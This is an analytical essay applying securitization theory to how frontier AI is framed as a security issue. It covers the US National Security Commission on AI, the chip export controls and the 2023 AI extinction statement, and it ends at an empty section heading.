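# Securitization Theory and the Framing of Frontier AI as a National Security Threat

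## How an issue becomes a security issue

Securitization theory, which comes from the field of international relations, describes how a public policy issue becomes a security issue. It was developed at a peace research institute in Copenhagen at the end of the Cold War, so its founders are called the Copenhagen School. In their view, an issue leaves ordinary politics when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, and the people whose agreement matters accept both the threat and the need for measures they would otherwise refuse. This whole process is called securitization. Scholars have used the theory to study migration, epidemics, climate change, the war on terrorism and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

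People describe frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as a weapon that a rival may get first, a hazard to all of humanity, or a product that needs better testing. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) studied twenty-five American texts and statements on AI from government bodies, technical organizations and the press. Some named an adversary and called for urgent action, while others described hazards that regulators could manage. The wording matters because governments usually have to publish product regulations and defend them in court, but can often act in secret against an enemy and explain themselves later.

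Securitization theory grew out of a debate in the 1980s, when many scholars wanted to widen the study of security from armies to poverty, pollution and migration, while traditionalists wanted to limit it to the use of force. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Ole Wæver (1995) complained that the wideners took the meaning of "security" for granted and kept adding issues to it until it threatened to cover everything politically desirable. He also doubted that more security was always better. People associate the word with the state and its defences, and he saw no reason to assume that a government would deal better with pollution by treating it like an invasion. Three years later, in *Security*, Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde (1998) developed these ideas into a full model with named parts.

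### From the claim to the broken rule

The process starts with a claim that something threatens survival, and Wæver set a strict standard for such claims. A security problem, in his definition, can undercut the political order within a state and so change the premises of every other question. A government that loses a trade dispute can still debate schools and pensions, but one that has been successfully invaded cannot, so preventing invasion takes priority over all other issues. Wæver took this pattern from war, which he understood, following the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, as a contest of wills in which each side has reason to use all its strength. He argued that the same pattern could appear in non-military matters.

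The 1998 book covers five sectors: military, political, economic, societal and environmental. In each sector, someone can point to a thing with a right to survive, which the book calls the referent object. It is often the state, but Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists others, including an industry, a national identity, a religious community and a single local species. Military activity is not always a security issue. In Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada's *Video Interview*, Buzan said that sending Danish peacekeepers to Bosnia was ordinary foreign policy because Denmark's survival did not depend on it.

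Whoever makes the claim is called the securitizing actor. This is usually a political leader or a ministry, though the 1998 book also counts lobbyists and pressure groups. Wæver wrote that a representative of the state who utters "security" claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" to stop the development in question. He traced this reasoning to the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, for whom a sovereign charged with keeping the peace must also judge what keeping it requires. Extraordinary measures are actions that people would refuse or punish in ordinary politics, and they can include secrecy, force, seizure of property, rule by decree and the suspension of rights. Wæver openly acknowledged that this right can be abused, and compared pressing a ruling elite for change it does not want to playing against an opponent who can rewrite the rules mid-game.

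A claim of this kind, together with its demand, is only a securitizing move. The two founding texts differ on who decides whether an issue becomes a security issue. In 1995 Wæver held that something is a security problem, by definition, when the elites declare it to be one. In the 1998 book, the decision belongs to an audience, the people whom the actor has to convince before the measures can go ahead. Without their agreement, the issue is not securitized. The standard for agreement is loose. In a passage that Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) reproduce in *'Securitization' revisited*, the claim must "gain enough resonance" to create a platform from which an actor could justify emergency measures.

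In a 2008 study of the British decision to invade Iraq, summarized by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, the political scientist Paul Roe distinguished two kinds of agreement. Moral support is agreement that the threat is real and that action is right. Formal support is the act that authorizes a measure, such as a legislative vote, a court ruling, or an official's order or signature. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to win moral support from the British public, but Parliament gave him formal support and the invasion went ahead. Formal support can be enough to start a war, but it may not be enough to sustain one. In the interview, Buzan gave the example of Vietnam, a contested securitization that collapsed when even Americans stopped believing that the threat justified what their government was doing.

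The last step is breaking ordinary rules. The 1998 book sorts issues into three categories. Non-political issues are those in which no public body takes an interest. Politicized issues are part of public policy, so officials make decisions about them, governments fund them, and opponents object. Securitized issues are handled outside the established rules of politics. In *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*, Wæver and Buzan (2020) defined "normal politics" as whatever passed as normal in a given society before someone claimed an exception, rejecting many readers' view that the theory works only in liberal democracies. Where secrecy is routine in government, keeping a secret breaks no rule and needs no security argument. Because each country is compared with its own earlier practice, the model can be applied to both Washington and Beijing, but the same act can count as extraordinary in one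 and routine in the other.

### Security as a speech act

The idea that connects these steps comes from the philosophy of language. John L. Austin observed that people perform some actions by using words, as when a bride says "I do" or a man leaves his watch to his brother in a will. He called such utterances performative. *Securitization Theory*, by Baele and Thomson, describes the three layers he found in them: what the speaker says (the locution), what the speaker does in saying it, such as warning or promising (the illocution), and the effect on listeners, such as fear (the perlocution).

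Saying "I do" at a wedding is an act that can succeed or fail, not a claim that can be true or false. It succeeds only if the couple are free to marry and say the right words in front of someone with the power to marry them. Austin called such requirements felicity conditions. Wæver treated "security" the same way. In his analysis, a minister who calls a development a threat to the nation's survival is moving it into a category where the state may use any means it has, even though the minister seems to be reporting a fact, so the interesting question is what happens because of the words.

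Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde modelled three "facilitating conditions" on Austin's. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, sets them out:

- **The form of the claim.** The speaker has to follow what the authors called the grammar of security. Stritzel, drawing on a later paper of Wæver's, gives its marks as survival, priority of action and urgency. "This software needs better oversight" lacks all of them.
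- **The speaker's authority.** The speaker's position in relation to the audience affects how likely the audience is to agree. State leaders have an advantage here because speaking about security is part of their job. A retired general or a celebrated scientist may have a smaller one.
- **Features of the threat.** Some dangers lend themselves to the claim more readily than others. Tanks on a border are the textbook example, since most people already regard them as dangerous.

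These conditions make a security claim more likely to succeed but don't guarantee it, and Wæver thought the possibility of failure was part of what such a claim means. A leader who invokes survival to block one particular challenge raises the stakes and risks their general authority. Wæver's main example of failure is Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades the communist regimes there had treated almost any contact with Western society as a threat. In earlier crises, the ruling party would remove its old leader, and a new one would regain the elite's loyalty by calling for the restoration of order. In 1989, as Wæver tells it, nobody in the inner circle wanted to take the lead and make that call. The regimes had lacked public legitimacy for years, but that year their own elites also stopped believing in them. The episode shows that the audience whose acceptance matters can be insiders rather than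 the general public.

It also shows that a state needs more than words to block a threat. Wæver noted that the state must have the means, such as enough soldiers to face a foreign army or a police force that will obey orders during unrest at home.

The theory treats the utterance as the act that makes something a security issue, but it also lets the audience decide. These ideas are in tension, because an utterance that needs the audience's acceptance is only a proposal. Stritzel found both positions on a single page of the 1998 book and concluded that the theory has two centres of gravity, the force of the words and a social process among people who already hold more or less power. He favoured the second. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, objected that the original framework looks only at dominant speakers and only at the moment when they intervene. Other scholars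 have argued that routine practices, such as linking databases or founding specialist agencies, can make something a security matter without any dramatic speech. Vuori defends the older reading and maintains that scholars can take context seriously without replacing speech-act theory with an account of social causes.

Stritzel has the stronger argument for studying actual cases. The transcript of a speech does not show who agreed with it or what they then allowed. Finding that out requires looking at votes, orders, budgets, polls and lawsuits, all of which belong to the process. The speech-act reading remains useful for recognizing a securitizing move, since the grammar of survival and urgency is in the text whether or not anyone accepted the move.

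### Whether the danger is real

An issue is securitized when it has been successfully portrayed as a security threat, whether or not the danger exists. Traffic kills many more people each year than terrorism does, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, yet societies accept road deaths as a fact of life and have fought wars and built surveillance programmes over terrorism.

Realists, the oldest school in international relations, find this evasive. They believe insecurity comes from things that are threatening in themselves, above all the armed forces of other states, and that analysts should measure those threats. An invading army is dangerous whether or not anyone has called it a threat, and a government that waits for a shared understanding of the danger may lose the country in the meantime. One could say the same of computers, since a flaw in a power station's software exists before any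 minister mentions it.

In the interview for Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada, Buzan replied that he was asking a different question. He wanted to know how societies come to see threats where there are none, which he called paranoia, or overlook real ones, which he called complacency. He did not deny that objective threats exist. His favourite example of complacency was asteroids. Scientists knew roughly how often rocks of each size hit the Earth, the technology to do something about it was available, and by his figures a person was more likely to die from an impact than in an aircraft. Industry would have welcomed the contracts, and Hollywood had made films about the danger. Still, he said, nobody had securitized the matter, and he admitted that he did not know why.

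The reply is fair up to a point. Even fifty tanks do not dictate a response, because somebody has to decide whether they are an invasion, a bluff or an exercise, and others have to believe it. But words like "paranoia" and "complacency" presuppose that someone can compare the portrayal with the danger, and the theory contains no method for doing so. The comparison has to come from elsewhere, from astronomers in the case of asteroids and from technical testing in the case of AI. The third facilitating condition gives the threat itself a small role, since it is easier to convince people of a threat with visible features, though visible features are not the same as real danger.

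Rita Floyd, a later scholar of securitization, defines an objective existential threat as one that endangers the survival of an actor or an order even if nobody has noticed it. E-IR, a website on international relations, quotes this definition. It makes it possible to ask whether a securitization was justified as well as whether it succeeded. A securitization can succeed without being justified, as when an actor persuades a legislature to grant emergency powers against a threat that does not exist. An actor may also fail to interest anyone in a danger that later turns out to be real.

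### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

People often talk about dangers without claiming that survival is at stake or calling for emergency measures. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, discussed a suggestion then common among writers on risk that risk had become the new security. On this view, governments now applied exceptional measures permanently, and to dangers that were hypothetical or less than existential. Corry distinguished the politics of risk from threat-based securitization and treated it as having its own logic.

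Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells apply a version of this distinction to AI, adapted from work by Rhinard and colleagues. Threat-based framing builds a scenario of direct harm to something valued, usually with an adversary in it, and calls for defence. It justifies secrecy and unconstrained action in the name of survival. Risk-based framing is about conditions that could lead to harm. It has no clear enemy, and the plan is to govern better and make the exposed thing more resilient, with precautions and safety margins. In ordinary politics the issue is one good among others, to be traded off against cost, convenience or growth. (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the middle category "risk-based securitization". Since it involves neither an emergency nor a broken rule, the plainer term "risk-based framing" avoids confusion.)

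One fact can pass through all three. Suppose a frontier AI model can find flaws in widely used software faster than human experts can.

| Framing | The fact, stated this way | The policy it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-based | A hostile state will soon use such a model to shut down our power and our hospitals. | Classify what the model can do, take control of who may use it, forbid its export, and act by order before the rival does. |
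| Risk-based | Such models make break-ins cheaper for many kinds of attacker, and nobody can say where the first serious one will come. | Test models before release, give the people who maintain software early access, require reports of incidents, and keep backup systems. |
| Ordinary politics | Such models do a security auditor's work at lower cost, and they sometimes get it wrong. | Settle who is liable for mistakes, decide what public agencies should buy, and argue over who pays for the repairs. |

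The technical facts are the same in every row. The threat version adds an enemy and a deadline, which provide a reason to skip the public argument expected under the other two versions. All three statements could be true at once, so an official who picks one isn't necessarily lying.

Single words are a poor guide to a speaker's framing, because people say "risk" when they mean an enemy and "threat" when they mean a nuisance. A document can also mix framings, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that the language of risk and regulation dominated the order, yet it treated AI as a special case and named national security as something at stake. Their counts of which themes occur together are more informative. Across the twenty-five texts, passages about an adversary overlapped with militarization eighteen times and with regulation once, while passages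 about catastrophe never overlapped with militarization but did overlap with regulation nineteen times. The sample is small and they chose and coded the texts themselves, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the contrast is large. In these texts, the presence of an enemy, rather than the severity of the imagined outcome, brought in the military.

In 1995, Wæver argued that environmental damage fits poorly into the language of security because nobody intends it, whereas security has traditionally concerned one actor trying to override another's will. Some frontier AI threats involve that kind of intent, such as a foreign intelligence service stealing a model, but others do not, such as an accident caused by a badly tested system.

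### Larger claims and the way back

A macrosecuritization has a referent object larger than any one country, such as a civilization or all of humanity, and groups smaller securitizations under it. Buzan's model was the Cold War, which set priorities for dozens of governments over decades, and he described the war on terrorism as a bid for the same status. Claims that AI endangers humanity belong in this category. They are in tension with national claims about the same technology, because states need to cooperate against a danger to everyone but have a reason not to cooperate with a rival they see as a threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that the two can coexist, with national efforts fitting under the global claim, but that competition between states can wreck the coordination that the global claim requires.

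An issue can also return from emergency treatment to ordinary political bargaining, a process called desecuritization. Wæver's example was détente, the easing of relations between the Western and Soviet blocs in the 1970s and 1980s. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, argued that one had to stabilize the status quo to overcome it. If the West removed some of the threats to the eastern regimes, he reasoned, they would lose their excuse for treating every visitor and newspaper as an attack. The political theorist Claudia Aradau pointed out that an issue can also pass from generals to experts, who manage it quietly as a technical risk, rather than to open debate. Wæver and Buzan accepted the correction.

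The Copenhagen School generally prefers desecuritization, since securitization tends to narrow choices, silence dissent and give power to a smaller group. Wæver and Buzan hold that desecuritization is better in the abstract, but that a particular situation may still call for securitization if the urgency gained outweighs these harms. Critics who want governments to treat climate change as an emergency are betting that it does in that case.

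### Five questions and a scale

The model turns into a set of questions for any episode in which someone presents frontier AI as a matter of security:

1. Who spoke, and with what authority?
2. What did the speaker want to protect, and from what?
3. Which measure did the speaker demand?
4. Whose acceptance did the measure need, and who gave it, in moral or in formal support?
5. Which ordinary rules did the measure break?

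The answers rarely come out as a plain yes or no. One scholar of trafficking in Central Asia, Nicole Jackson, proposed a change of policy as the sign that a securitization has taken place, and Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka object that policies change by degrees. A scale copes with degrees better than a single test does. Four steps are enough:

1. **Move only.** An actor makes the claim and the demand, and no audience that matters takes them up.
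2. **Partial acceptance.** Some of the people whose agreement counts accept the threat, or accept it without the measure. Moral support may be wide, but the vote, order or signature is missing.
3. **Measures within ordinary rules.** The claim brings formal support and something happens, but through channels that were open anyway: a budget line, a new office, a statute that passes after debate, a regulation that companies can challenge in court.
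4. **Extraordinary measures.** A government does something that it would not have got away with before the claim, judged by that country's own earlier practice.

This test is stricter than the one in the 1998 book, which required only that emergency measures had become possible. It is also easier to apply, because an act that broke a rule usually leaves a record, while a possibility is hard to observe. But a securitization may be complete in people's minds years before any government uses it, and the scale will place such a case only at the second step.

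The steps show how far the measures went, so the fourth question, about acceptance, has to be answered separately. A government can seize or forbid something before seeking agreement, or without ever seeking it. Such a case reaches the fourth step without acceptance, and by the Copenhagen School's own definition it is an extraordinary measure but not a securitization, at least until an audience accepts it.

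## The US National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2021

In 2018 the US Congress set up a temporary body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), to advise on what AI would mean for the country's defence. The commissioners reported in March 2021 that the United States was in a contest with China over AI and might lose it. They had no power to order anything themselves, so legislators and officials had to decide how to respond, and they left a fairly good record of what they adopted.

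Congress's request to the commission already leaned towards competition. It was part of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, one of the annual laws that set military policy. According to the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report, the subjects included national competitiveness, ways to sustain a technological advantage, investment, the workforce, ethics and the risks of military use. An instruction to sustain an advantage implies that the country has one and would be worse off without it.

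Congress and the executive branch nominated fifteen commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Other members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google Cloud, as well as academics and people with intelligence backgrounds.

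### A lead that might be lost

The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* said that America's technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade. Schmidt and Work's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* said that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era."

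The immediate referent object is therefore a lead over other countries. This fits securitization theory awkwardly, because a country can fall to second place in a technology and still survive. The commissioners tied the lead to two things that people do say must survive, the country's safety and the future of democracy. On safety, they argued that the armed forces could lose their technical edge within ten years, and that human operators without AI would be unable to keep up with AI-enabled cyber attacks, drone swarms or missiles. On democracy, they called the race a contest of values and pointed to China's use of AI for surveillance and repression.

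Schmidt and Work made a better case for hurrying than a general appeal to alarm. They borrowed former secretary of state Henry Kissinger's dilemma that a government has the most freedom to act when it knows least, and has often lost that freedom by the time it knows enough. They were also concerned that most of the world's cutting-edge chips came from a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China. A recent shortage of ordinary chips had cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5 billion, and a blockade would cost far more.

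The measures they wanted were mostly money and new offices:

- $40 billion to expand federal AI research, with non-defence funding doubling each year until it reached $32 billion a year in 2026
- about $35 billion to bring advanced chipmaking back to the United States
- a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president
- an academy and a civilian reserve corps to train technologists for government, and easier immigration for skilled workers
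- armed forces and intelligence agencies that were "AI-ready" by 2025
- tighter export controls and closer screening of foreign investment

The commissioners framed AI as a threat, but they mostly proposed spending, and little on this list would break a rule. Schmidt and Work came closest when they asked readers to set aside an ordinary objection because of the emergency, writing that this was no time for "abstract criticism of industrial policy or fears of deficit spending". Even so, they wanted Congress to approve the money in the usual way, and compared the spending to that on the interstate highways of the 1950s. The commissioners also asked for stronger privacy oversight and a public commitment that only humans could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, though they opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

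### Counting the words

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure that framing in a study that included twenty-five American texts, one of them the commission's report. They searched the websites of executive departments for documents that explicitly connected AI with national security or emerging threats, then added statements by scientific groups, think tanks and independent experts, and articles from CNN and *The New York Times*. They marked passages with thirty codes, such as "threat", "adversary" and "regulation". They took the first codes from securitization theory and added others after an initial reading.

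Across the twenty-five texts, the code "security" appears 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "control" 659, "militarization" 575, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255. "Regulation" coincided with "risk" sixty-six times and with "threat" only seven. Some gap was to be expected because "risk" appears about three times as often as "threat", but per use of each code, "regulation" still coincided with "risk" roughly three times as often. Two of the texts had no security framing at all, including a 2024 State Department statement on AI and development.

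Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mainly compare the commission's document with Biden's 2023 executive order. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings in the commission's document and 1.60% in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% and 20.32%, respectively. "Risk" alone accounted for 42.24% of codings in the order. They also counted 696 references to China in the commission's document.

It isn't clear which document that was. They date it to 2019 and cite the interim report that the commission published that November, but the final report seems the more likely source. NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) has only 96 pages, and the last 27 contain its references, so 696 mentions would mean about seven per page, or ten per page of text. Seven per page is possible in a document about rivalry with China. But the final report, which a federal catalogue lists under Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021),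 has 756 pages, so the same count would mean a little under one mention per page.

One explanation they cautiously suggest is that threat-based texts came mostly from Donald Trump's first presidency and risk-based ones from Biden's. The commissioners approved the final report on March 1, 2021, about six weeks after Biden took office. If the researchers coded that report, it is a poor example of a Trump-era document, although most of the work on it dates from Trump's presidency. Their other explanation doesn't depend on the date. It is that defence bodies talk about enemies because dealing with enemies is their job, and departments that regulate talk about regulation.

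That explanation also limits what the percentages can show. An executive order gives agencies instructions, many of them about rules, so "regulation" should be common in it. A commission on national defence will discuss the military whatever it thinks of China. The highest "militarization" figure that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report, 43.7%, belongs to a 2020 briefing by the Congressional Research Service, which informs legislators and does not campaign for policies. The code evidently reflects a document's topic as well as its attitude. The researchers also do not describe any test of whether a second reader would have coded the passages the same way. The gap between the commission and the order is probably too large for coding errors to explain, but it is a gap in wording, and counting the word "China" cannot show whether any senator was persuaded.

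### The argument for talking about risk

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend risk-based framing. They argue that a government that defines AI by an enemy can bypass ordinary decision-making more easily, keeps up a sense of permanent crisis, and diverts money from other needs to strategic aims. Its rivals respond by spending more and taking less care. In the worst case, a state might bomb another's data centres to stop it from completing a decisive system. As an example of how far such thinking had gone by 2024, they cite a proposal from a separate advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

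Risk management, by contrast, can use existing regulators. Biden's order required developers of models above a certain size to report on their training and test results, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that aircraft and drug makers have long had similar duties. They would eventually like AI to stop being framed as a security issue at all. They admit that talk of risk can also do harm by making insecurity feel permanent and encouraging people to police themselves.

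They also concede that national security motives can do some good. The United States gave up its biological weapons for its own national security, and the world became safer. A rule requiring AI companies to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from Chinese spies would also keep the weights from terrorists.

This argument is reasonable, but the word counts give it little support. The argument rests on a judgement about how governments behave once they have named an enemy, and on rival states coming to trust one another enough to manage risks together, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells list as a condition. Someone who thinks China is close to a decisive military advantage will reject both, and will see the risk framing as what Buzan called complacency. Analysing texts can't settle this disagreement, which is about China's intentions and how much of an advantage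 AI gives.

### What Congress accepted

The Debrief reported that after the commissioners voted to approve the final report, Schmidt told them that "we have to now sell this to the key decision makers". The audience that mattered was a small group in Congress, the White House and the Pentagon.

Much of the commission's audience needed little persuading. When four commissioners testified before a House panel, the presiding member welcomed them as coming from "a commission created by this committee", according to the record of the U.S. House of Representatives. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari thanked departments for lending the commission civilian and military staff, and members of Congress for working closely with it. The Copenhagen School's model separates the actor from the audience. Here the audience had commissioned the claim and helped prepare it, which makes its acceptance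 more likely but also weaker evidence that the argument was good.

The commissioners made acceptance even easier by publishing work before the final report. They released an initial report in July 2019, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and memoranda in between. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) included an appendix of draft legislation for sympathetic members of Congress to copy. The commission later pressed Congress to keep its provisions in the final defence bill, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Urges Congress To Retain Key Recommendations*.

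The commission succeeded in shaping legislation. By its own count, reported by ExecutiveGov (2021), more than 19 of its recommendations went into the defence act for fiscal year 2021. Elise Stefanik, a Republican representative who had helped to create the commission, said at a convention covered by MeriTalk that she and her colleagues had integrated many of the recommendations. These included the National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal research spending, and a provision making the Pentagon's Joint AI Center report directly to the secretary of defense. Her account documents the commission's influence because she worked on the provisions herself.

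Others also influenced the act. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* claims that the university institute played a leading role in shaping the plan for a National AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power and data for researchers. The figure of nineteen is also hard to judge without knowing how many recommendations the commission had made by then. FDD (2020), a Washington think tank, estimated that commissions that don't follow a disaster usually have about 31% of their recommendations adopted in full. A sister commission on cyberspace was about to get 25 of its 52 legislative proposals into the same act.

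The act became law on January 1, 2021, two months before the final report, so these successes belong to the earlier and more modest recommendations. The clearest statutory response to the final report is weaker. Section 247 of the following year's act, which AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247* lists as enacted, covers reports and briefings. It requires the secretary of defense to tell Congress how the Pentagon is responding to the commission's recommendations, as Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* explains, but it does not require the Pentagon to agree with them.

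The final report asked for about $35 billion to revive American chipmaking, and the government later paid for factories, but the report could not have inspired the subsidy programme because Congress had authorized it before the report was published. BENS's *Current and Emerging US Federal Policy Response* records that Congress did so in the January 2021 act, using text from a separate bill, the CHIPS for America Act. The commissioners may still have helped that bill along, since they had been recommending support for AI hardware since early 2020.

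The commission reached the third step on the four-step scale. Congress gave formal support and created offices, reporting duties and research programmes through the ordinary legislative process.

### From the China framing to the chip controls

The most forceful American measure against Chinese AI came in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted exports to China of the chips and chipmaking technology behind advanced AI. People often see the commission's influence in these restrictions, and the reasoning is similar. *Technology Protection*, the chapter on export controls in NSCAI's final report, argued that the United States should use such controls to slow a rival's own industry as well as to deny it sensitive goods. "It boils down to semiconductors," a commission official told Reuters in a story that The Financial Express ran as *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to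 prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*.

The controls proposed in NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) were narrower and concentrated on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. A few companies in the Netherlands and Japan make the advanced ones, so the American, Dutch and Japanese governments could together deny them to China. The commissioners wanted those governments to refuse licences by default for extreme ultraviolet machines, the most advanced type, and for older immersion machines, which can still make fairly modern chips. But they warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could badly damage American chipmakers and make the United States less competitive. For high-end AI chips, they wanted sellers only to certify that the buyer would not use them to abuse human rights and to report sales to China every quarter.

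The administration went further than this on chips, but on chipmaking machines the outcome has fallen short of what the commission wanted. ASML, the Dutch lithography company, sold most of its immersion systems to China in 2024 because the rules barred only specific Chinese companies from buying them, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. The controls would probably match the commission's blueprint more closely if it had been their source.

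A more likely explanation is that the commissioners and the officials who wrote the controls shared a view of China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) noted that several of Biden's national security officials had written before taking office that managing the challenge from China should be an organizing principle of foreign policy. Congress had also passed a law in 2018 requiring new controls on emerging technologies. The chip controls follow from the China framing, but the commission was one of several groups promoting it.

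The government did not use that framing to justify the measure publicly in 2022. According to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, the written justification dealt with China's military and weapons of mass destruction, and some allies thought it did not fully explain reversing twenty-five years of trade policy. The larger reason, the strategic importance of frontier AI, became clear only with the National Security Memorandum of October 2024, so an audience abroad had to go along with the measure for two years before getting the full argument.

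The memorandum covers many of the same subjects as the commission, including skilled immigration, government hiring and the Pentagon's slow purchasing, but the commission is not among its documented origins. Biden's 2023 order required it, and officials told CSIS that early Cold War strategy papers on nuclear weapons and space had inspired it. The commission may have influenced the memorandum by making its ideas familiar in Washington, but this is hard to prove.

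The chip controls also belong on the third step because they work through licences from a government department, which is an ordinary instrument. However, the abruptness of the 2022 reversal puts them close to the fourth.

### Whose security, and whose business

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology who followed the commission's public meetings, thought its members had settled the important questions before they began. In an interview with Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*, she objected to the assumption that security comes from military dominance and that military dominance comes from AI. The United States already spent as much on defence as the next ten countries together and had some 800 bases abroad, so she found it odd to present the country as vulnerable. She thought arms races come about partly because people announce them. Announcing a race turns an investment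 that could be debated into a necessity, and gives the other side a reason to invest too.

She also denied that the commission was independent, since its members came largely from technology companies, defence and intelligence agencies, and universities with military funding. A Wired article, *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021), reported that the commissioners' companies competed for Pentagon contracts and that Schmidt had invested in Rebellion Defense, a military contractor. The recommendations support this criticism to some extent. The commissioners asked the government to build research infrastructure out of cloud computing and to arrange commercial cloud credits for universities, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud computing.

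The commissioners' interest in their conclusions doesn't make those conclusions false, and few people without ties to the industry knew enough to judge how fast AI was moving. Suchman's figures for bases and budgets also don't weaken the commission's strongest argument, which is that the chip supply is fragile, because more bases can't make up for a chip plant that has stopped shipping. She described AI as little more than data analysis, with film recommendations as her example, and that description is much less convincing now that general-purpose models can do so much else. Her point about arms races holds up better, because the commissioners could have warned about the chip supply without describing the whole field as a race against China.

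The commissioners were still writing when the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence told them, in *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), that competition between great powers "cannot be the sole focus" of security thinking about AI. Covid-19 had by then killed more than 200,000 Americans, and the commission's first two reports had not dealt with pandemics. The three organizations also wanted attention to accidents in power grids and nuclear command systems, and to "flash wars" that automated weapons might start before anyone could intervene. They still agreed that the United States should try to keep its commercial and military edge.

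Some of this appears in the final report. The commissioners called for biosecurity to become a top priority and for talks with competitors about AI's effect on stability in a crisis. But they added these proposals to a strategy for winning. The privacy group EPIC, in *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021), complained that the commissioners had recommended assessments, audits and a task force without proposing any substantive limits on AI for Congress to enact.

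The commission closed on October 1, 2021. Schmidt then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which presents its work as a continuation of the commission's. Reporting on that circle for *Fortune*, Goldman (2025) described large AI companies and the Washington establishment as "fusing interests".

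## Warnings that AI threatens all of humanity

The NSCAI's commissioners wanted to protect an American lead over China. Since 2023 another group, mostly scientists, has tried to make humanity the referent object and to persuade governments that AI endangers both them and their rivals. In the theory's terms, this is an attempt at macrosecuritization. Several governments and the heads of some AI companies have accepted the warning, but the two leading AI countries have agreed to very little in response.

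### The extinction statement

On May 30, 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement with a long list of signatures. The sentence reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The list in the center's *Statement on AI Risk* also includes Chinese academics, among them Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

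The sentence is short enough to take apart:

- "Mitigating the risk of extinction" is a claim about survival, the first mark of the grammar of security. Readers have to work out for themselves that it means the extinction of humanity. The signers gave no probability, no date and no account of how it would happen. "Mitigating" is a risk manager's word, for making a danger smaller rather than defeating it.
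- "From AI" covers every kind of system, although the press release is about "advanced, future AI systems". No country or company appears, so there is no enemy.
- "Should be a global priority" supplies the second mark, priority of action, but weakly. It is *a* priority, and a global one, which makes it everyone's duty and no particular government's. The third mark, urgency, is missing.
- "Alongside other societal-scale risks" puts AI level with other dangers. By Wæver's strict standard, a security problem comes before every other question.
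- "Such as pandemics and nuclear war" points to two different kinds of remedy. Nobody has to intend a pandemic, and health agencies deal with it. Nuclear war is something that hostile governments threaten each other with, and they have limited the danger through deterrence and treaties.

The signers did not ask for a pause, a law, a treaty or an agency. Without a demand, their statement is only half of a securitizing move, and is closer to a risk-based framing with the largest possible referent object. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, supplied part of the missing demand by calling for new institutions and for as much effort as the world had put into preventing nuclear war.

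The statement's vagueness let people sign who would never have agreed on a policy. This helped the organizers, who wanted to make it easier to voice worries about extinction from AI and to let experts see how many others shared them. But a government could also agree with every word and do nothing. In the discussion under the launch announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, one reader argued that governments already neglect pandemics and nuclear war, so giving AI the same priority would not be very reassuring. That reader would have added climate change, and others replied that the comparison would have drawn attacks from both left and right.

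The most common public objection, according to the same discussion, was that large AI companies wanted heavy regulation because smaller competitors could not afford it. Supporters answered that most of the signers were academics, who would gain nothing from such rules.

It is hard to say how many people the statement persuaded, because some of its audience already agreed. The press release cites a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. Hobson and Corry (2023) point out in *Existential security* that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had already discussed existential risks with AI executives. They cite a *Guardian* report, published five days before the statement, that his office had acknowledged an "existential" risk from AI for the first time.

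### Red lines and safety authorities

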